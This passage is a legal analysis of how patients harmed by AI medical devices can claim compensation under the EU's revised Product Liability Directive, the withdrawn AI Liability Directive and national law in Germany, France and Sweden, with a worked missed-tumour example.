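This rule is hard to reconcile with Article 7(1), under which a product without the safety that the law requires *is* defective. As Wagner wrote to the Bundestag, a court cannot both establish a defect and merely presume it. The difference matters because a manufacturer can rebut a presumed defect but not an established one. One solution would be to apply Article 7(1) to rules that set a level of safety, and the presumption to supporting duties such as logging. A device without logs may still be safe, and its manufacturer could rebut the presumption by proving that. Wagner expects that the Court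 of Justice will have to resolve the contradiction.

The safety and performance requirements of the Medical Device Regulation already apply, including the rule that a device must achieve the performance its manufacturer intended. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, data quality and logging, were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 August 2028. Devices already on the market by then will come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly. Until the duties apply to a device, a patient cannot use a breach of the logging duty to trigger the presumption.

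These duties may never apply to medical devices directly. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation. The proposal would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's annexes where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. If it becomes law in that form, patients will have to rely mainly on breaches of the device rules.

The last situation is an obvious malfunction that causes damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The example in recital 46 is an exploding glass bottle. An insulin app that recommends ten times the normal dose should qualify, and so should a program that displays another patient's scan. A missed tumour usually will not qualify, because the program appears to work normally and even a good program misses some. Julian Kulaga of the DIHK complained to the Bundestag that companies can hardly predict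 what this presumption will mean for AI systems, which are opaque and change over time.

### When the court must presume the causal link

Under Article 10(3), the court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. Under Recital 47, courts judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. If a program applies radiation to the wrong place and the patient has burns there, the patient does not have to rule out every other cause. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna who helped to develop the revised Directive, told the Bundestag that this presumption probably differs little from the inferences German courts already draw from typical sequences of events.

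Article 10(3) applies where "it has been established" that the product is defective, but the wording leaves open whether an unrebutted presumption of a defect is enough. A patient will argue that it is, so that the first presumption can trigger the one in Article 10(3). A manufacturer will answer that the patient must prove the defect fully. The patient's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because otherwise a manufacturer that withheld evidence could still benefit from the uncertainty it had created.

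Article 10(4) helps patients who have received the manufacturer's evidence but still face excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. They need to show only that what they cannot otherwise prove is likely, and the court must then presume it.

AI devices will often meet the first condition, that the difficulties of proof are excessive. Recital 48 of the directive lists innovative medical devices and machine learning among the factors that make a case complex. The patient has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but does not have to prove it, explain how the AI works or show why its features make causation harder to establish. The manufacturer can contest the difficulties, for example by pointing to clear test results that any expert could read.

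Much will therefore depend on how courts interpret "likely", which the Directive does not define. Recital 48 clarifies only that the standard is lower than the high degree of probability that many national courts require.

### An invented case: the missed lung tumour

Suppose a hospital uses a program to look for lung tumours on chest X-rays. The program misses a tumour on an image from a portable scanner, and doctors find the tumour a year later, when they can no longer cure it. The manufacturer declares a sensitivity of 95%, but the data it discloses in court show a sensitivity of only 82% on images from portable scanners.

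Out of 1,000 tumours, a program with the declared sensitivity of 95% would miss 50. This program misses 180 on portable scanners, so 130 of its misses, or about 72%, are excess. If nothing more is known about the patient's tumour, there is a 72% probability that a program performing as declared would have found it. Suppose medical experts estimate a 60% probability that finding it a year earlier would have avoided the harm. If the two probabilities are independent, the probability that the defect caused the harm is 0.72 × 0.60, or about 43%.

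The patient has a good chance of proving the defect because the program performs worse than declared, which can also breach the Medical Device Regulation's performance requirement. The manufacturer might reply that 95% was an average across all scanners, or that the manual excluded portable ones, but neither fact alone makes performance of 82% safe.

Causation is much harder to prove. A German court normally requires near certainty, so a 43% probability that the defect caused the harm would not be enough. The patient would also lose in a court that required only a probability above 50%.

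Under Article 10(4), the result depends on how the court reads "likely". If the whole chain must exceed 50%, the patient still loses. If the court assesses each step separately, the patient succeeds, since the steps are 72% and 60% likely. But this reading is hard to justify, because a long chain of fairly likely steps can be very unlikely as a whole. The patient would also succeed if "likely" includes a substantial probability below 50%. Recital 48 gives some support to this reading. It requires only that the defect be "a likely cause" of the damage, and an injury can have several likely causes.

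Article 10(3) might make the calculation unnecessary. Late treatment is the typical result of a program that misses tumours, so the patient will argue that the court must presume the causal link. The manufacturer will answer that the damage is the incurable cancer, which is also common among patients whose tumours doctors find early. The court then has to decide how broadly to define the *kind* of damage.

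If a presumption applies, the manufacturer must rebut it, and the best figure it can cite is the 57% probability that the defect made no difference. That would not be enough in Germany, where a party normally has to prove the opposite of a legal presumption to the full standard of proof. Whether a patient wins with a 43% probability that the defect made a difference can therefore depend on whether the presumption applies.

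If courts use only these averages, they will make errors whether they compensate every patient or none. If all 180 patients with missed tumours suffer the same harm, the defect caused it in about 78 cases. Compensating everyone would make the manufacturer pay for the other 102 injuries, which it did not cause, and compensating no one would leave the 78 patients harmed by the defect without compensation. Awarding each patient 43% of their loss would avoid both results, and French courts already compensate some patients for a lost chance of recovery. It is unclear whether a lost chance counts as personal injury under the revised Directive.

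Both sides therefore need evidence about the individual tumour. An expert could run the old image through a corrected version that reaches 95% on portable scanners. If that version finds the tumour, the 72% probability rises to nearly 100%, and the probability of the whole chain rises to about 60%. If it also misses the tumour, the manufacturer has a strong defence. The manufacturer could also show that the cancer had already spread by the date of the first scan, or that the radiologist never looked at the program's result.

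The manufacturer can also challenge the 82%. If it comes from a test in which the program found nine of only 11 tumours, it may be due to chance, since a program with a true sensitivity of 95% would do that badly about one time in ten. The assumption of independence may also be wrong, because the tumours that the program misses only on portable scanners may be unusually small, and the benefit of finding those early may be higher or lower than 60%.

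### Do the rules reverse the burden of proof?

Industry representatives believe that the new rules come close to reversing the burden of proof. The DIHK wrote to the Bundestag that disclosure conflicts with basic principles of German civil procedure and forces companies to document product development completely. A failed test could count against a company that had not recorded how it fixed the problem. Bellinghausen told the Bundestag that until now claimants have lost when the evidence was unclear, and that this happened quite often. He fears "liability for complexity", or even for a mere suspicion of a defect, if courts set a low threshold for "likely", perhaps to avoid a difficult investigation.

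Bellinghausen gave the example of a hip implant that fails in a patient who runs marathons. The manufacturer would find it very difficult to prove that the running caused the failure. But he also accepted that claimants need help in cases about software and AI, because they cannot look inside the product.

Most of the rules fall well short of reversing the burden of proof. The patient has to prove a breach, a malfunction or a typical injury before the court presumes anything, and a manufacturer can avoid the presumption for non-disclosure by disclosing its evidence. The objection is stronger against Article 10(4), because many AI devices will count as complex and a low threshold for "likely" would in practice shift the burden for a whole class of products. Recital 48 states that the rule should avoid a reversal, so courts have good reason to require specific evidence, such as the 82% figure,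 rather than just a bad outcome.

Schmidt-Kessel wanted the German Act to state that the manufacturer can rebut the presumptions, because the bill left this to its explanatory notes. Wagner called warnings about a litigation industry exaggerated. He argued that the European rules, unlike American discovery, require a plausible claim and limit disclosure to what is necessary.

Consumer groups worry more that injured people will never get that far. The vzbv welcomed the German government's decision not to tie plausibility to a fixed probability, because some claimants have far less information than others. A patient who knows only that a program read the scan and that cancer appeared later may still fail to obtain the data needed to make the claim plausible.

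Expert costs are another obstacle, and the revised Directive does not regulate them. The patient in the lung tumour case might need a radiologist, a cancer specialist and a statistician. A German court can require the claimant to advance the fees of court-appointed experts, and the losing party normally pays both sides' costs. Joint proceedings would reduce the cost per patient, because one analysis of the portable-scanner data could serve all 180 patients. Each patient would still need separate medical evidence on whether earlier treatment would have helped.

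## What did withdrawing the AI Liability Directive mean for claims against doctors and hospitals?

The withdrawal left the law as it was. A patient who blames a doctor or hospital still has to rely on national law, which in most member states means proving fault.

A patient may need to sue the doctor or hospital because the device was not defective. A hospital might run a program on children although the manufacturer tested it only on adults, or fail to install a safety update. A doctor might accept a result that plainly contradicts the patient's symptoms. Even if the device was defective, suing the hospital may be worthwhile when the manufacturer is insolvent.

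Courts usually compare the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable professional, but medicine has little settled practice on using AI. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) note in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* that if a psychiatrist overrides a program's recommendation and the patient comes to harm, a court may have to decide whether this was sound judgement or neglect of an available tool. They propose that doctors know a program's limits, check that it suits the patient and record their reasons in high-stakes cases, and that hospitals train staff, test the program locally and monitor it. These proposals are not legal standards. They also stress that complying with EU safety rules does not prove that the care was reasonable.

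### What the proposal would have added

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have left the definition of fault to national law and made fault-based claims easier to prove.

Under Article 3, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. Patients could have requested this before suing if their claim was plausible and the company or hospital had refused to hand the evidence over. During a lawsuit, the court could also have ordered disclosure from someone other than the defendant, once the patient had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could have rebutted that presumption.

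Article 4 would have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output, or its failure to produce one. The patient would first have had to establish a breach of a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage. It would also have had to be reasonably likely that the breach influenced the output. A hospital could have breached such a duty by ignoring the instructions for use or feeding the system unsuitable data.

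Suppose the manual for the lung tumour program in the previous section excludes portable scanners, but the hospital uses one anyway. Under Article 4, the court could have presumed that this misuse led to the missed tumour. The patient would still have had to prove, without help from Article 4, that missing the tumour caused the harm. In that example, finding it a year earlier would have had only a 60% chance of avoiding the harm.

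Recital 15 was a bigger limitation for medicine. It excluded damage caused by a human assessment where "the AI system only provided information or advice" that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. But much clinical software works this way. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* (Solaiman and Malik, 2024) describes medical AI as mainly decision support, with the final decision left to a professional.

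In *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps*, Duffourc and Gerke (2023) concluded that the proposed AI Liability Directive probably covered a healthcare provider's fault before the AI produced its output, but not after. On that reading, the presumption of causation could have applied to a hospital that fed the program unsuitable images, but not to a doctor who carelessly accepted the result.

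Courts might have narrowed the exclusion for harm "caused by a human assessment". In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone suggests that this phrase does not cover harm if the AI's advice substantially shaped the assessment. She draws on *Schufa* (C-634/21), a Court of Justice ruling on credit scores. Her reading would have helped a patient whose radiologist approved results without really looking at the images, but would have done little for one whose radiologist studied the scan and was still misled.

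For patients, the most useful part of the proposal was probably access to the hospital's evidence. Patients can usually get their own medical records, but these rarely show how the hospital tested a program, trained its staff or responded to earlier errors. The revised Directive's disclosure rules apply to product claims, so they do not help a patient who sues a hospital only for using a device carelessly. However, recital 15 concerned the scope of the whole proposal, so it would have restricted disclosure too.

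### Why the Commission withdrew it

The European Parliament suspended its work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In a September 2024 study, Parliament's research service recommended a broader law covering all software, according to *AI liability directive*, Parliament's official history of the proposal.

In October 2024, several governments, led by France, opposed the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing overlap with product liability law and a lack of court cases (Bertuzzi, 2024, *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU's AI Liability Directive*). At a meeting on 11 November, a large share of member states saw no added value in the proposal, and France, Italy and Denmark were especially vocal (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*).

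Parliament was divided too. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity among MEPs* describes a debate in the internal market committee on 28 January 2025. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was drafting the committee's opinion, rejected the proposal and wanted to see the effects of the revised Product Liability Directive first. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said stakeholders knew of no case that existing law would not cover. Social Democrats and the radical left supported the proposal, as did Axel Voss, the German centre-right member leading Parliament's work on it, who wanted to harmonise 27 different liability laws.

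The Commission listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its work programme, published on 11 February 2025. It gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" in *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025) and promised to assess whether another proposal or approach was needed. In May the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

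Some politicians suspect that the Commission withdrew the directive under American pressure. Just before the February announcement, US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, where he also met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, asked the Commission for its documents on the withdrawal and sued when it did not answer, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that the Commission had acted under US pressure and said it wanted to improve competitiveness by cutting bureaucracy, according to TechCrunch's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*.

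The timing suggests American influence, but only weakly. Governments had opposed the proposal for months, and Frattone also thinks its prospects were already poor before the summit. But the Commission's "no foreseeable agreement" was a prediction. Voss had not yet published his draft report, and Poland, which was chairing the Council's meetings, had expressed interest in continuing. Resistance within the EU is enough to explain the withdrawal, though American pressure may have affected its timing.

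### Could a patient have nobody to sue?

Duffourc and Gerke argued that patients could fall into a liability gap even if both 2022 proposals became law. They described two hypothetical cases involving black-box AI, whose reasoning humans cannot follow.

In one scenario, a patient's cancer has spread and doctors do not know where it began. A program predicts the origin from genetic data, and a doctor uses the prediction to plan treatment. The doctor has no way to check the prediction, which turns out to be wrong, and the patient is harmed.

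In the other case, a program reads X-rays without a radiologist. It issues the final report if it finds nothing abnormal and refers the remaining images to a human. It reports one abnormal X-ray as normal, so the patient's diagnosis comes too late.

Duffourc and Gerke considered a successful claim against either the manufacturer or the healthcare provider "extremely unlikely" if the manufacturer had met all safety requirements, designed the device reasonably and given proper warnings, and the hospital had chosen and introduced the device with care.

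The revised Directive as adopted defines control by who can change or update the device, not by whether anyone can explain its output. The argument that a court might find no defect because the AI's reasoning was outside the manufacturer's control therefore no longer holds. Complying with safety rules does not rule out a defect, and a warning cannot cure one.

Their assumption that both devices worked as designed is harder to answer. If the cancer-origin program is right in 90% of cases, as its manufacturer declares, and a court accepts that level of safety, a patient in the other 10% has no product claim. The revised Directive leaves this gap open because it does not change the position of the doctor, who may have acted reasonably in relying on the program.

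Patients lose protection mainly when the device makes a mistake that a competent doctor would have avoided. Duffourc and Gerke point out that the patient could have sued a human pathologist who made the same mistake. The patient would have had that claim only if the pathologist's work fell below the professional standard, because patients are generally not compensated for errors that a competent doctor could also make.

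The X-ray-reading program could easily make such a mistake, and a court might treat an obvious miss as a defect even if the program is accurate on average. The hospital is also more exposed to liability than Duffourc and Gerke assumed. If accepted practice is for a radiologist to read every X-ray, a hospital that lets a program read them alone may be negligent, even if the device is properly certified.

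The cancer-origin program is different if no doctor could have identified the origin without it. The patient has no claim, but would not have had one without AI either, unless a doctor relying on other tests would have chosen a better treatment.

### The same patient in Germany, France and Sweden

The outcome of the X-ray patient's claim depends heavily on the country. Suppose a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, and experts again estimate a 60% chance that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

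In Germany, the patient must normally prove that the treatment fell below professional standards and that this caused the injury. Courts are cautious about treating a wrong diagnosis as an error if the doctor's interpretation was defensible. But under section 630h of the Civil Code, a court presumes an error if the injury came from a risk that the hospital could fully control, and courts have applied this idea to faulty equipment. A patient could argue that the presumption also covers a program to which the hospital gave the whole task, though the hospital would reply that nobody can fully control the output of a black-box program.

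Section 630h also reverses the burden of proof on causation after a gross error, meaning one that a doctor simply must not make. The reversal goes further than Article 4 of the withdrawn proposal because it covers the link between the error and the injury. A 60% chance that the error caused the injury would probably be too low for a claim to succeed after an ordinary error, but enough after a gross one.

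In France, liability depends on whether the hospital is public. Since 2003, administrative courts have held public hospitals liable without fault when equipment or products they use for treatment fail. The Court of Justice examined this rule in its 2011 *Dutrueux* judgment (C-495/10). A heated mattress with a faulty temperature control had burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery at Besançon University Hospital. The hospital argued that only the manufacturer should be liable under the 1985 Directive. The Court held that the Directive did not govern the liability of a hospital that merely used a defective product, so France could hold the hospital liable without fault as long as the manufacturer could still be held liable.

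The reasoning should also apply under the revised Directive, which still leaves liability on grounds other than a product's defectiveness to national law. A patient harmed by a malfunctioning AI device in a French public hospital could therefore claim from the hospital without proving fault. It is less clear whether a program that misses a tumour while performing as declared has "failed". If it has not failed, or if the patient was in a private clinic, the patient generally has to prove fault. A French court can then compensate the patient for the lost chance, here 60% of the loss.

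France also has a national fund for serious medical accidents that were nobody's fault. It covers abnormal consequences of medical care, so it would probably not help a patient whose tumour kept growing undetected.

Sweden requires healthcare providers to carry patient insurance, which pays without proof of fault. Under the Patient Injury Act of 1996, this insurance covers injuries from causes including faulty medical equipment and incorrect diagnosis. A diagnosis is judged against what an experienced specialist would have done, so it should not matter whether a radiologist or a program misread the X-ray. The patient must show that a causal link to the injury is more likely than not, and a probability of 60% is enough.

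| Country | What the patient must show | Likely result with a 60% chance of avoiding the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A treatment error | Nothing after an ordinary error, full compensation after a gross one |
| France, public hospital | Fault or a failure of the equipment | 60% of the loss |
| Sweden | That an experienced specialist would have found the tumour | Full compensation |

If the chance were 40%, the Swedish patient would get nothing, the French patient would get 40% of the loss, and the German patient could still win if the error was gross.

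The AI Liability Directive would have done little to even out these results. It would have added nothing to claims that need no proof of fault, such as those under the Swedish insurance or the French equipment rule. It also excluded contractual claims, and German patients usually have a treatment contract with their doctor or hospital, although they can also sue for wrongful injury. Member states can still introduce similar rules on disclosure and causation for fault-based claims.

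### The debate on new rules

The dispute over the withdrawal resumed in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

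Kokalari's answer is incomplete for an injured patient, because the AI Act gives no right to damages and its main duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2028. Złotowski's earlier argument for waiting is stronger, since the revised Product Liability Directive may resolve many cases that once seemed to need a new law. But the Directive does not cover a hospital that merely uses a device badly, so it cannot show whether patients need more help with claims against hospitals.

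Not everyone on the centre-right opposes new rules. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*, Voss and Benifei, an Italian Socialist, asked the Commission to revive an updated version of the proposal. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir in October 2026 that both men and van Sparrentak still saw gaps in the law (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). But the current debate is mostly about AI agents that cause harm during testing, so a new law might do little for patients.

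*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, goes further and recommends no-fault liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible. In 2020, Parliament had already called for no-fault liability for operators of such systems. The withdrawn directive would only have required the Commission to review the idea five years after the transposition deadline.

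If such a law required neither a defect nor fault, it could compensate both of Duffourc and Gerke's patients, and they would know whom to sue. But much depends on whom it treats as the operator and which errors it covers. A hospital that had to pay for every miss by a program, but only for negligent misses by its radiologists, might avoid the program even where it is safer. Limiting liability to errors that an experienced specialist would have avoided, as Sweden does for diagnoses, would reduce this problem.
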